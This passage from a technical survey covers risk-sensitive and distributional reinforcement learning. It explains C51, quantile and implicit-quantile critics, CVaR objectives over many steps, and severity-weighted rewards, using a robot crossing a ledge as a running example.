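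The ends of C51's grid of return values matter more for catastrophes. C51 treats any return beyond the grid's limits as equal to the nearest limit, so if the grid stops at −10, a fall scored as −1,000 is treated the same as one scored as −10. A designer who gives disasters very low returns has to widen the grid, which makes it coarser unless they also add more values.

An example from the game *Space Invaders* resembles the slip. Three of the actions fired the laser too early, which eventually lost the game, and the learned distributions for those actions put substantial probability on a return of 0, while those for the safe actions did not. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that the method succeeds partly because it keeps losing and surviving separate instead of averaging them into a return that never occurs.

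### Quantiles

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) reverses the scheme. Its algorithm, QR-DQN, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. It represents a distribution by N returns, each with probability 1/N, which are the quantiles at the midpoint levels 1/(2N), 3/(2N) and so on. With N = 5, the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For the slip state, the correct quantiles are −1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and their average is exactly 0.6.

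The network learns each quantile through a lopsided loss. For level τ, an estimate θ and a target y, the loss is

τ × (y − θ) if y ≥ θ, and (1 − τ) × (θ − y) if y < θ.

At τ = 0.1, a target above the estimate pushes it up by 0.1 of a step, and a target below pushes it down by 0.9 of a step. The pushes balance when one target in ten lies below the estimate, which is the definition of the 10% quantile. The algorithm computes the targets from the next state's quantiles and compares every current quantile with every target. Since the quantiles can take any value, the designer no longer needs to set limits on the return.

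Dabney and colleagues checked their results in a small, two-room grid world with random gusts. They compared the return distribution learned for the start state with the returns from 1,000 simulated episodes under the same policy, and the gap shrank as training went on. The theory covers this case, where the policy is fixed and the world is small.

The number of quantiles, N, limits how rare an outcome the method can represent. A disaster with a probability below the lowest quantile level, 1/(2N), appears in none of the quantiles. With N = 5, the lowest level is 10%, so the quantiles capture the 20% chance of a fall at the slip state but miss the 2% chance at the start of the ledge, where all five equal 1. The danger disappears from the estimate as the algorithm works backwards from the slip. With N = 200, which Dabney and colleagues used for Atari, the lowest level is 1/400 and four levels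 lie below 2%, so four of the 200 quantiles correctly equal −1.

Below that floor, even the estimated mean is wrong. Suppose 1 episode in 1,000, on average, ends in a disaster that returns −1,000, and every other episode returns 1. The true mean is about 0, and an ordinary value function would learn it, given enough data. QR-DQN's 200 quantiles would all equal 1, and so would their average, which it uses to choose actions. A smoothed version of the loss, which performed better on Atari, makes the cut-off less sharp. When trained directly on these returns with that loss, the lowest quantile falls to about 0.6, but it would fall just as far if the disaster returned only −1.

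### Sampling the levels

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, removed the fixed quantile levels. Their network, usually called IQN, takes a level between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the return at that level. Training draws levels at random and applies the quantile loss to each. The size of the network and the amount of training then limit the resolution, although training seldom draws levels far out in the tail.

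An IQN agent estimates an action's mean return by averaging the network's outputs at quantile levels drawn from 0 to 1. To estimate CVaR at risk level α, it draws the levels only from 0 to α. The same trained network can therefore give either estimate at decision time. Drawing from the tail also makes the agent less likely to miss rare events. The agent used 32 draws per decision, and at the start of the ledge there is a 52% chance that none of 32 draws from the full range falls in the worst 2%. If the draws come from the worst 10%, that chance is below one in a thousand.

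In the experiments, the choice of quantile levels also determined the next action used in the training target, so risk aversion affected learning as well as the final decisions. Across six Atari games, the agent using CVaR at α = 0.1 scored clearly higher than the ordinary agent in two, *Asterix* and *Assault*, and somewhat lower in two others. Dabney and colleagues could not fully explain the gains, but they suggest that caution may keep a player alive longer, which in many games means more points. The experiment measured average scores, so it shows little about rare disasters. Choosing actions by CVaR at each state also does not necessarily maximise the CVaR of the whole episode.

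These methods' better-known results came from agents that maximised the mean return. Over 57 Atari games, the median score as a percentage of a human player's was 79% for DQN, a standard agent that learns only means, 178% for C51, 193% for QR-DQN and 218% for IQN. These scores are good evidence that predicting a distribution helps a network learn, but not that the predicted tails are right. More recently, *Value Flows* (2025) refined the approximation by replacing bins and quantiles with flow-based generative models, and it puts extra training effort where the return has high variance. But high variance does not always mean danger. A state with an even chance of returning 1 or 3 has a variance of 1, while the slip state's is 0.64.

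### A Gaussian critic

A cheaper approximation keeps two numbers, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and assumes a bell curve. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this. In an actor-critic method, one network (the actor) is the policy and another (the critic) estimates how good its actions are. WCSAC has an additional critic for safety costs, and it penalises the actor according to the estimated CVaR of those costs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the formula, which for returns instead of costs becomes

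CVaR ≈ μ − σ × φ(z)/α,

where φ is the standard normal density and z is the standard normal's α-quantile.

At the slip state, μ is 0.6 and σ is 0.8, so at α = 0.2 the formula gives −0.52, which is 0.48 above the true value of −1.

For the two routes as a whole, the errors run in both directions.

| Risk level | Ledge, true | Ledge, Gaussian | Detour, true | Detour, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
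| α = 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| α = 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.50 |
| α = 0.01 | −1 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.37 |

At α = 0.10, the bell curve overestimates the risk on the ledge and reverses the ranking of the routes. At α = 0.01, it ranks them correctly but misses most of the risk, because it represents a rare, large loss as moderate variation around the mean.

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), which uses a Gaussian critic for driving, acknowledges that a Gaussian has one peak and light tails. It justifies the choice by noting that the algorithm needs CVaR at every update, which a Gaussian gives quickly by formula, and that the collision penalty limits the loss. The loss on the ledge is limited too, but the estimate at α = 0.01 is still off by 1.21. A Gaussian fits better when the return is the sum of many small, fairly independent amounts. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* tested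 its own version of WCSAC on four simulated locomotion tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. In two of them, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes stayed within the limit on all three training runs.

Yang and colleagues replaced the bell curve with an IQN critic in a 2023 version of WCSAC, and *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on the same design. A flexible critic can still misestimate risk. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC sets the strength of its safety penalty from the critic's risk estimate. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too weak and the agent breaks the safety limit.

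### Chance and ignorance

A value distribution describes chance in the world (aleatoric uncertainty), such as whether a boot slips, but not how unsure the agent should be about its own estimates (epistemic uncertainty). *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates the two by considering many possible models of the environment. Each model has its own distribution of returns, which reflects chance, while differences in mean return between models reflect epistemic uncertainty.

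If one robot knows that 20% of slips end in a fall, and another thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 40%, both should give the next slip a 20% chance of ending in a fall. But more experience would change only the second robot's forecast. A robot that has never slipped may have learned a narrow distribution of returns around 1 because it has no data that would widen it.

Whether an outcome looks random depends on what the agent can observe. In *Pong*, Bellemare and colleagues found two peaks in the learned distribution because the timing of a reward depended on part of the game's memory that the agent could not see. A robot's slips on ice that its camera cannot detect would likewise look random to it.

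A common way to estimate ignorance is to train several critics separately and see where they disagree. Suppose one critic puts the chance of a fall after a slip at 0% and another puts it at 40%. At α = 0.2, their CVaRs are 1 and −1, which average 0. Pooling the two distributions first gives a 20% chance of a fall and a CVaR of −1. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) proves that the CVaR of the pooled distribution is never higher than the average of the separate CVaRs. An agent that maximises the pooled CVaR is therefore more cautious where the critics disagree, without an extra term in the objective.

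### RACER

Stachowicz and Levine built RACER for a one-tenth-scale car that learns to drive fast over rough ground, where a rollover can damage the car and interrupts training. The critic is a group of networks, each outputting probabilities over fixed bins, as in C51. The actor maximises the CVaR of the pooled distribution. Training also widens the predicted distribution for actions the car is not yet allowed to take, so that untried speeds look uncertain.

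The third component is a speed limit that starts low, so that early mistakes happen at low speed. The algorithm adjusts the limit to raise CVaR, and therefore increases it only once the critics predict good returns near the current limit with enough confidence.

On a real figure-of-eight course, the car failed twice during training with RACER and four times with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that maximises the mean return plus a bonus for varied actions. Two of SAC's failures, but none of RACER's, happened above 2 metres per second. RACER also reached a higher final speed, 3.32 metres per second against SAC's 2.92. Stachowicz and Levine write that failures fell by more than half, but the drop from four to two is exactly half, and a difference this small could easily be due to luck.

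The simulations are more informative. Each figure below is an average over five training runs of 250,000 steps, and a failure is a rollover.

| Method | Failures, flat ground | Speed, flat (m/s) | Failures, bumpy ground | Speed, bumpy (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| WCSAC | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without model uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
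| RACER without speed limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

RACER had about a quarter as many failures as SAC and drove faster. Removing either the model uncertainty or the speed limits raised failures by roughly half or more, though both reduced versions still did far better than SAC. The comparison with WCSAC is weaker evidence about bell curves than it seems, because WCSAC's training was unstable and the two methods differ in several other ways.

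A rollover in these simulations ended the episode with zero reward and no special penalty. The return was still low because the car would otherwise have kept earning reward for speed towards its goal. CVaR was useful in RACER partly because catastrophes had the lowest returns. In the crowd experiment by Markowitz and colleagues, by contrast, an early collision could score better than a slow, safe run.

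Stachowicz and Levine also examined the critic's predictions during two dangerous moments. In one, the mean return stayed high until shortly before the car rolled over, while CVaR dropped as soon as a single network in the group gave the rollover a noticeable probability. In the other, the critic detected the same danger, but the car steered in the direction of the roll and recovered, so the value distribution identified a near miss as it happened. These two examples were chosen for illustration and don't show how often this works.

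### Whether the learned distributions are right

Everything above depends on the learned distribution matching the real one at dangerous states. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this directly, by picking states with a substantial probability of catastrophe and comparing that probability with the learned one. The closest work is *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026), a single-author preprint that reports an audit with discouraging results.

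Prasad trained C51, QR-DQN and IQN agents on simplified versions of three Atari games, in 33 runs. He looked for states where the learned distributions of the two best actions cross, so that neither action is better at every quantile. The distributions for the ledge and the detour cross because the ledge is worse in the worst 2% of episodes and better in the next 3%. In these states, a risk-averse agent and a mean-maximising one may choose differently. Prasad then restarted the game from saved copies of each state and played each action 2,000 times to find the real distributions.

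Among the states with the largest predicted trade-offs, the replays contradicted 40% to 95% of the predictions, depending on the game and algorithm. For QR-DQN, they confirmed none of the predictions at 735 states, and the predicted and real trade-offs were almost uncorrelated. Some of the worst errors came in *Breakout* after the ball was lost. All 2,000 futures had the same return, but the network predicted two wide, crossing distributions.

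Using the predictions to choose actions had mixed results. When the two actions actually differed in CVaR at α = 0.1, QR-DQN's estimate picked the safer one 81% of the time in *Breakout*, compared with 44% for an agent that chose by the mean. In *Seaquest* the figures were 34% and 63%, so using the risk estimate was worse than ignoring risk. Prasad found nothing in the networks' outputs that a user could use to determine which case applied. Training with CVaR did not help, and averaging five networks helped only a little. This result is a reason not to assume that an ensemble corrects errors in the tail, though it does not refute RACER, which pools its networks differently.

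The same audit gave a very different result in a game that Prasad built to contain real risks. At each of ten steps, the agent could take a fixed reward or a gamble with the same mean, and it could see the size of the gamble. The replays confirmed 97% of the predictions, and the correlation was 0.92. The networks can evidently learn risk when it is large, frequent and easy to see. In the Atari-style games, real trade-offs between the leading actions were small or absent, and the networks predicted spurious ones.

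A slip with a one in five chance of a fall is closer to the gambling game, provided the agent slips often enough to learn from it. A direct test would be easy in a simulator, where restarting 2,000 times just after a slip would measure the chance of a fall to within about two percentage points. Prasad's entire set of experiments cost less than $9 in computing time. Each restart would need different random numbers. Prasad at first copied the random number generator along with the simulator, so every replay had the same outcome and all the predicted risk looked false.

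## Applying tail risk over many steps

On Atari, the IQN agents chose each action by its CVaR from the current state onward. This method can fail to maximise the CVaR of the whole episode because tail averages don't combine from one step to the next as ordinary averages do.

### Why past rewards matter

Bellman's equation works for the mean because the overall mean is the average of the next states' means, weighted by their probabilities. Nothing else about those states affects the result. With a fall scored as −1, the slip state has a mean return of 0.6 and the state after a safe step has a mean return of 1, so the mean return from the start of the ledge is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.96.

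CVaR lacks this property. At α = 0.2, the slip state has a CVaR of −1 and the start of the ledge has a CVaR of 0.8. If every slip ended in a fall, the slip state's CVaR would still be −1, but the CVaR at the start would drop to 0. The CVaR of each next state is therefore not enough to calculate the CVaR of the episode.

The best action can also depend on rewards the agent has already received. Suppose that in 4% of episodes the robot breaks an instrument on the way to the ravine. This reduces its reward by 2 points but does not affect its ability to cross. At α = 0.05, the four possible plans score as follows:

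| Route if the instrument broke | Route if it is intact | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge | Detour | −0.832 |
| Detour | Detour | −0.840 |
| Ledge | Ledge | −1.032 |
| Detour | Ledge | −1.040 |

Episodes with a broken instrument fall in the worst 5% whichever route the robot takes, so only their mean matters, and the ledge has the higher mean. The remaining 1% comes from the worst episodes with an intact instrument, which are falls on the ledge and time-outs on the detour. The best plan therefore sends the robot over the ledge only after the instrument breaks, although the crossing is equally dangerous either way.

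Lim and Malik describe a more intuitive pattern, in which an agent that has collected a large reward can take more risk. CVaR permits this too, because once no outcome can bring the episode into the tail, the remaining actions all have the same CVaR.

### A running budget

The standard solution comes from *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011). It starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is the maximum over η of η − E[(η − R)+]/α. The agent has to maximise this over both η and its policy, in either order. With η fixed, it maximises the expected value of −(η − R)+, which is a risk-neutral problem with a single payoff at the end.

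That payoff depends on the total reward, which the ordinary state does not include, so Bäuerle and Ott add a running budget b to the state. The budget starts at η and becomes (b − r)/γ after a reward r. Without discounting, b is the amount the agent must still earn to reach η. The final payoff is −(b)+, or minus any part of the budget left unearned, and an ordinary Bellman equation holds for the enlarged state. Bäuerle and Ott prove that the best policy needs no other information about the past.

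The last step is a search over η. At the ravine, with a fall scored as −1, the best policy is the detour for η between 0 and 2/3 and the ledge for η between 2/3 and 1. At α = 0.045, the objective is 0 at η = 0, falls to −0.07 at η = 2/3, and rises to 0.11 at η = 1. The objective is highest at η = 1, so the ledge is the best choice at this risk level.

The dip in the middle can trap a simple search. Lim and Malik describe a procedure that finds the best policy for the current η, resets η to the α-quantile of that policy's returns, and repeats. Starting from η = 0, it selects the detour, whose 4.5% quantile is also 0, and stops. For a single policy the objective has no such dips, but the best policy changes with η, so a reliable search has to cover the whole range of η.

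Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, define time consistency as the requirement that a policy optimal at the start remains optimal at every later decision. An agent that recalculates CVaR at the same α partway through an episode can violate this requirement. Bäuerle and Ott point out that an agent with a fixed η does not. Its penalty for falling short of η stays the same, so after each step its original plan is still the best one for the updated budget.

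Their paper also shows that CVaR can fail to penalize avoidable losses. In one example, converted to returns, the agent has a 50% chance of an unavoidable loss worth 0.4 after discounting. In the other half of episodes, it can either lose nothing or needlessly lose 0.2. At α = 0.5, both plans have a CVaR of −0.4, because the unavoidable losses fill the tail and the 0.2 loss falls outside it.

### What the budget does with a terminal reward

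If a robot is rewarded only at the end of an episode and there is no discounting, its budget stays at η until then, whether or not it slips. The budget is the only quantity that static CVaR adds to the state, so this addition doesn't record near misses. Discounting makes the budget grow, but the growth depends only on elapsed time.

The budget is unnecessary here because η − (η − R)+ equals min(R, η), the return clipped at η. For a fixed η, optimizing static CVaR is therefore equivalent to ordinary risk-neutral training on a clipped terminal reward. The next table shows the effect at the ravine.

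| η | Success | Time-out | Fall | Mean, ledge | Mean, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.47 | 0.475 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.02 | 0 |

Clipping lowers the reward for success and leaves the other two unchanged, so falls count for more by comparison. The risk level α matters only through the choice of η.

For any given policy, the objective is piecewise linear in η, with breakpoints at the possible returns, so its maximum always lies at one of them. For the robot at the ravine, these are 1, 0 and −1. Setting η to −1 would make all three outcomes equal, which leaves static CVaR with two useful settings. At η = 1 the agent maximises the original mean, and at η = 0 it only avoids falls and gains nothing from reaching the goal. A designer who wants something in between, such as a success worth half a point, has to change the reward.

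### Nested CVaR

The alternative is to apply CVaR again at every step. Ruszczyński gave this approach its general form in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2010), which introduces Markov risk measures and derives dynamic programming equations for them. In Lim and Malik's version for CVaR, the value of action a in state x is

D(x, a) = CVaR of [r + γ × max over a′ of D(x′, a′)],

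where x′ is the next state. The equation looks like Bellman's with the expectation replaced by CVaR, and an agent can solve it in the same way, working backwards from the end.

At α = 0.2, with a fall scored as −1 and no discounting, the slip state has a value of −1 because the worst fifth of its outcomes are all falls. The start of the ledge leads to the slip state in 10% of crossings and to a state worth 1 in the rest. The worst fifth at the start is therefore half −1 and half 1, which gives a nested value of 0. The static CVaR at the start is 0.8.

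On a route where the robot falls in 2% of crossings with no slip beforehand, static and nested CVaR both equal 0.8 because only one step is uncertain. Nested CVaR therefore penalises near misses, unlike static CVaR.

| Route | Static CVaR, α = 0.2 | Nested CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge (10% slip, then 20% fall) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Sudden 2% fall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Detour, sudden 5% time-out | 0.75 | 0.75 |
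| Detour, 12.5% fall behind, then 40% time-out | 0.75 | 0.375 |

The adversarial form of CVaR explains the gap. In the static case, an adversary can raise the probability of each whole episode by a factor of at most 1/α, which is five here, so the chance of a fall rises from 2% to 10%. In the nested case, the adversary can apply the factor of five at every step. The chance of a slip rises from 10% to 50% and the chance of a fall after a slip rises from 20% to 100%, so half of all crossings end in a fall.

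Nested CVaR is not law-invariant, because it depends on how the risk unfolds as well as on the distribution of final returns. It can therefore reverse a ranking that every monotone, law-invariant criterion must keep. Even if a fall and a time-out both score 0, nested CVaR gives the ledge 0.5 and the detour 0.75 when time-outs are sudden. It correctly favors the detour here, but for reasons that have little to do with the harm a fall causes. If the robot can see that it is running late, the detour scores only 0.375, and nested CVaR favors the ledge.

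### Whether visible danger should count for more

One argument for nested CVaR is that the agent keeps to its plans. Suppose the robot can call for rescue after a slip, and the rescue ends the episode without damage and with a return of 0. At α = 0.2, the plan to carry on after a slip has a static CVaR of 0.8 and the plan to call for rescue has 0.5, so the robot plans to carry on. But if it recalculates CVaR just after slipping, carrying on scores −1 and rescue scores 0, so it switches to rescue. Under nested CVaR, rescue scores higher both before and after the slip.

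A second argument for nested CVaR is that it protects against errors in the probabilities. It suits a designer who suspects that the probabilities at each step could be wrong, because the nested adversary can raise them by a factor of up to 1/α, which is 5 when α = 0.2. If rain makes half of all slips end in a fall, the chance that a slip leads to a fall is 2.5 times higher, so nested CVaR covers this case without a penalty for slips in the reward.

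The objections seem stronger to me than a plain dislike of caution would suggest, though, because the penalty falls on information.

If a robot cannot detect slips, its chance of a fall is only 2% given what it observes, so its crossing has a nested CVaR of 0.8. If an engineer adds a slip sensor and the option of rescue, the best nested score drops to 0.5, even though the robot could ignore the sensor and do as well as before. An agent that maximizes nested CVaR and can influence what it observes would therefore have a reason to avoid warnings.

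The penalty also depends on how many stages the warning is spread over. If a fall requires three successive stages, each with a probability of 27%, its probability is still about 2%. But each stage is more likely than α = 0.2, so the adversary can make all three certain, and the route scores −1.

Nested CVaR can err in the opposite direction when falls come without warning. Suppose an episode has ten crossings in a row, each with a 2% chance of a sudden fall that ends the episode at −1. The robot falls in about 18% of episodes, and static CVaR at α = 0.2 is −0.83. Nested CVaR raises each 2% chance to 10%, which gives a 65% chance of a fall and a score of only −0.30. Muni and colleagues describe nested policies as hard to interpret and often too conservative, while Lim and Malik note that nested CVaR can also be too optimistic.

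Nested CVaR is a reasonable hedge when the agent cannot choose what it observes and the chances of recovery are doubtful. Its penalty for near misses is hard to control because it depends on α and on the sequence of warnings. Recording each slip in the return gives the designer more control.

### Choosing actions by each state's CVaR

Choosing each action by the CVaR of its value distribution is neither nested nor static CVaR. It differs from nested CVaR because it passes back the full distribution of returns from the chosen action, and from static CVaR because it ignores what the agent has already earned. Lim and Malik used two small examples to prove that this rule can miss both the nested and the static optimum. Their proof is symbolic, but its conditions hold when, for example, α = 0.2, the chance of trouble is 30% and the consolation reward is 0.05.

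In the first example, the agent chooses at the start between a certain return of 0.05 and a gamble. The gamble returns 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leads to a danger state, from which the agent again gets 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The gamble therefore returns 0 in 9% of episodes, so its CVaR is 0.11/0.2 = 0.55, and the rule chooses it. But its nested CVaR is 0, because the bad branch has a 30% probability at each stage and so fills the worst fifth of outcomes, which makes the certain 0.05 the nested optimum.

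The second example moves the choice to the danger state, which the agent reaches 30% of the time. There it can either gamble, with a 30% chance of 0, or accept 0.05. Measured from that state, the gamble has a CVaR of 0, so an agent following the rule accepts 0.05. The whole episode then returns 0.05 in 30% of cases and has a static CVaR of 0.05. Gambling would have given a static CVaR of 0.55.

Lim and Malik fix this by tracking a threshold s during the episode. It starts at the α-quantile of the return and changes with each reward, as Bäuerle and Ott's budget does. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected value of −(s − Z)+, where Z is the future return. In the second example, s stays at 1, so gambling scores −0.3 and accepting 0.05 scores −0.95, and the agent correctly gambles.

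This method keeps one distribution for each state and action, whatever the threshold, so its guarantee covers only problems where some optimal policy depends only on the current state. Even for these problems, Lim and Malik leave open whether learning converges to the right distribution. They show only that it is a fixed point under certain conditions.

They tested the method on a task with three decisions. At each one, the agent chose between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a steadier one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Over the whole episode, the risky reward is the better choice when α is above about 0.63, because good and bad draws partly cancel. When the last decision is judged alone, the risky reward is better only above about 0.83. The simple rule is therefore too cautious between these levels. The new method achieved a higher CVaR at every level they tested.

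The method also did better at deciding when to exercise stock options. Lim and Malik trained it on simulated prices fitted to ten large American companies' shares from 2005 to 2015, then tested it on real prices from 2016 to 2019. In the Atari game *Asterix*, the method generally achieved a better CVaR at α = 0.25, while the simple rule had a worse mean and CVaR than an agent that ignored risk. The game result comes from only three training runs, and Lim and Malik acknowledge that longer training could change it.

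*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) removes the restriction by learning a separate distribution for each combination of state, action and "stock", which is a running total of past rewards plus a starting value. The starting value corresponds to η with its sign reversed. The theory covers CVaR and many other objectives, including keeping a return close to a target. The paper's agent, DηN, combines QR-DQN with the stock. In *Pong*, the researchers could make a single trained agent aim for different final scores by changing the starting stock.

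Moghimi and colleagues extend the approach to other forms of discounting. They also prove that, for smooth objectives with discounting, the agent becomes nearly risk-neutral far into a long episode. This happens because discounting makes late rewards small, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a small range. Designers who use such an objective to prevent late disasters may therefore get much less caution than they expect from the risk setting.

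### Dividing the risk level between states

Another family of methods adds a risk level to the state instead of a budget, which is sound for a fixed policy. An adversary shifts probability between the possible next states. If it changes a state's probability from p to ζ, that state's new risk level is αζ/p. The CVaR of the episode is the lowest weighted average of the states' CVaRs that the adversary can achieve.

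At the start of the ledge, with α = 0.2, the adversary can leave the chance of a slip at 10%. The slip state then keeps a risk level of 0.2 and a CVaR of −1, so the average is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. If the adversary raises the chance to 50%, the slip state's risk level becomes 1 and its CVaR is the mean, 0.6, so the average is again 0.8. Nested CVaR gives the ledge a value of 0 because it combines the 50% chance with the CVaR of −1.

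In 2015, Chow and colleagues used this decomposition to search for the best policy, and several later algorithms adopted it. Hau and colleagues showed that the search can fail no matter how finely the algorithm divides the range of risk levels. In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and an episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The second state always gives a reward of 10.

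If the agent takes the certain 0, the worst half of episodes all return 0, so CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half is made up of the 20% of all episodes that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so CVaR is (−10 + 3)/0.5 = −14. The best achievable CVaR is 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

The error arises because the decomposition lets the agent choose its action after the adversary has moved. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy first, and the adversary then chooses the worst probabilities for it. Under the decomposition, the adversary's best choice is to give the first state a weight of 0.6. At that weight, the gamble and the certain 0 both have a CVaR of 0, and the other state contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the total is 4. No real policy achieves this value, and an algorithm that broke the tie in favor of the gamble would get −14.

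This error matters especially in safety work because it makes a policy look safer than it is. Hau and colleagues list an application to motion planning for automated vehicles among the work affected. Muni and colleagues report that Godbout and Durand, in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), also found that the decomposition does not recover the optimal policy. The problem does not affect methods that use a reward budget. A related decomposition does work for VaR, where the minimum over probabilities that causes the error does not arise.

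### Rewards at every step

A practical weakness of Bäuerle and Ott's method is that it gives a reward only at the end, even if the original task rewards the agent at every step. In tasks that never formally end, the reward disappears from the equation for the value function. Muni and colleagues prove that a value of zero everywhere then satisfies the equation, so an algorithm that starts from zero learns nothing. Bäuerle and Ott avoid this by restricting which value functions they allow, but this restriction is hard to enforce in a neural network.

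Muni and colleagues instead pay the agent as its shortfall changes. They write the budget with the opposite sign, as z = −b, and give each step the reward

z₋ − (r + z)₋,

where x₋ is the size of a negative number and zero for a positive one. This is the shortfall before the step minus the shortfall after it. In their example, z starts at 0, γ is 0.5, and the original rewards are 1, −3 and 1. The first reward builds a cushion and earns nothing, the second uses up the cushion and creates a shortfall of 1, and the third reduces the shortfall. The new rewards are therefore 0, −1 and 1. Their discounted total is −0.25, which is exactly the final payoff in Bäuerle and Ott's version.

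With these rewards, the equation has a single bounded solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting guess. The algorithm rounds the budget to a grid of values. After each real step, it can calculate what would have happened to every budget on the grid and update them all. This addresses Lim and Malik's concern that an agent might have to repeat the same experience under many thresholds. One training run also produces policies for every α. Predictive CVaR Q-learning, another 2026 method, gets its step-by-step equation from two learned functions, but only for tasks of finite length.

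Muni and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot crossing a grid with craters. Each step carried a penalty of 1, entering a crater carried a penalty of 10, and the robot sometimes moved in an unintended direction. They used 5,000 budget levels and ten training runs, then simulated 10,000 episodes for each policy. As α fell from 1 to 0.01, the robot increasingly took a longer, safer route and entered fewer craters. At low α, the method's policy had a higher CVaR than a policy trained on the mean. Learning from experience gave nearly the same results as calculating from a known model, except for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the preferred route changed.

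These results support the theory on a small problem where the designer had already given craters a large penalty. They do not show that the method works with neural networks, which Muni and colleagues leave to future work. Precision could also require much more computation when α is small, because their bound on the error from rounding the budget is proportional to 1/α, making it a hundred times as large at α = 0.01 as at α = 1.

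The per-step reward has the form of potential-based shaping, a kind of reward shaping that preserves the ranking of policies. In such shaping, the designer assigns each state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward. If Φ = −z₋, then, since the next z is (r + z)/γ, the added reward is

−γ × ((r + z)/γ)₋ + z₋ = z₋ − (r + z)₋.

On the enlarged state, Muni and colleagues' reward is therefore pure shaping, because it spreads Bäuerle and Ott's final payoff over the episode without changing how policies rank for any given starting budget. Compared with the original task of maximising the mean return, however, the same reward defines a new objective. Whether a reward counts as shaping or as a new objective thus depends on what the designer includes in the state and which objective the reward is compared with.

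The method cannot create intermediate signals from a terminal reward. Whenever r is 0, the formula gives z₋ − z₋ = 0, so the robot at the ravine receives no signal when it slips or recovers. If the designer set a penalty of 0.5 for a slip, a robot with η = 1 would receive −0.5 when it slipped, and its budget would reflect the near miss until the episode ended.

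## Weighting outcomes by severity

Severity weights give a fall and a time-out different values, and tail criteria and learned distributions depend on that difference. Designers attach the weights to the way an episode ends, to a separate cost signal with a limit, or to near misses.

### Injury risk and impact speed

Driving has an unusually good source of severity weights, because accident researchers have measured how injuries depend on speed. Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, used two of the resulting curves. For a pedestrian struck at v km/h, the risk of death is about

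1/(1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v)),

which gives 1.5% at 30 km/h, 8% at 50 km/h and 35% at 70 km/h. For a car occupant whose speed changes by Δv miles per hour in the crash, it is about (Δv/71)^4.

The simulated car faced a likely collision within 0.25 to 1.5 seconds and could both brake and steer. One reward subtracted 1 for every person involved in a collision, while the other subtracted each person's risk according to the curves. When the likely collision was half a second away, pedestrians had the following risks of severe injury.

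| Policy | 10 m/s | 20 m/s | 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking in a straight line | 0.89% | 5.40% | 6.08% |
| Fixed penalty per person | 0.17% | 2.46% | 2.86% |
| Penalty from injury curves | 0.05% | 1.09% | 3.49% |

The injury-based penalty worked better at the two lower speeds and worse at the highest. For car occupants at 20 m/s, the fixed penalty produced a policy with a slightly higher risk than plain braking (0.47% against 0.37%), while the injury-based penalty cut the risk to 0.001%. Porav and Newman judged every policy by the same curves that defined the injury-based penalty, so we should expect that penalty to have some advantage.

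Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg use a simpler scale in *How to Brake?* (2025). Three vehicles drive in a line, the front one brakes hard, and the middle one has to avoid colliding with either of the others. When two vehicles collide, each one's harm is the square of their relative speed multiplied by the other vehicle's share of their combined mass. If a one-tonne car and a four-tonne truck collide at 10 m/s, the car's harm is 80 and the truck's is 20. The two harms always add up to the squared relative speed, so mass affects how the harm is divided but not the total.

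Squaring the speed can also change which outcome is preferred. Two collisions at 7 m/s have a total harm of 98, slightly less than the 100 for one collision at 10 m/s, whereas a fixed penalty per collision favors the single collision. In simulation, the learned policies caused less average harm than the best constant braking force at every spacing tested. Full braking by the middle vehicle was worst because the vehicle behind could not stop as quickly.

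Scales like these separate catastrophes from harmless failures and grade everything in between, but a near miss still costs nothing.

### A separate cost with a limit

A designer can also keep harm out of the reward. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the environment returns a cost as well as a reward at each step. The agent solves

maximise E[return] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, use a common yes-or-no version, in which a step that violates a safety rule costs 1 and any other step costs 0. The designer then has to decide how many violations are tolerable, not how bad each one is.

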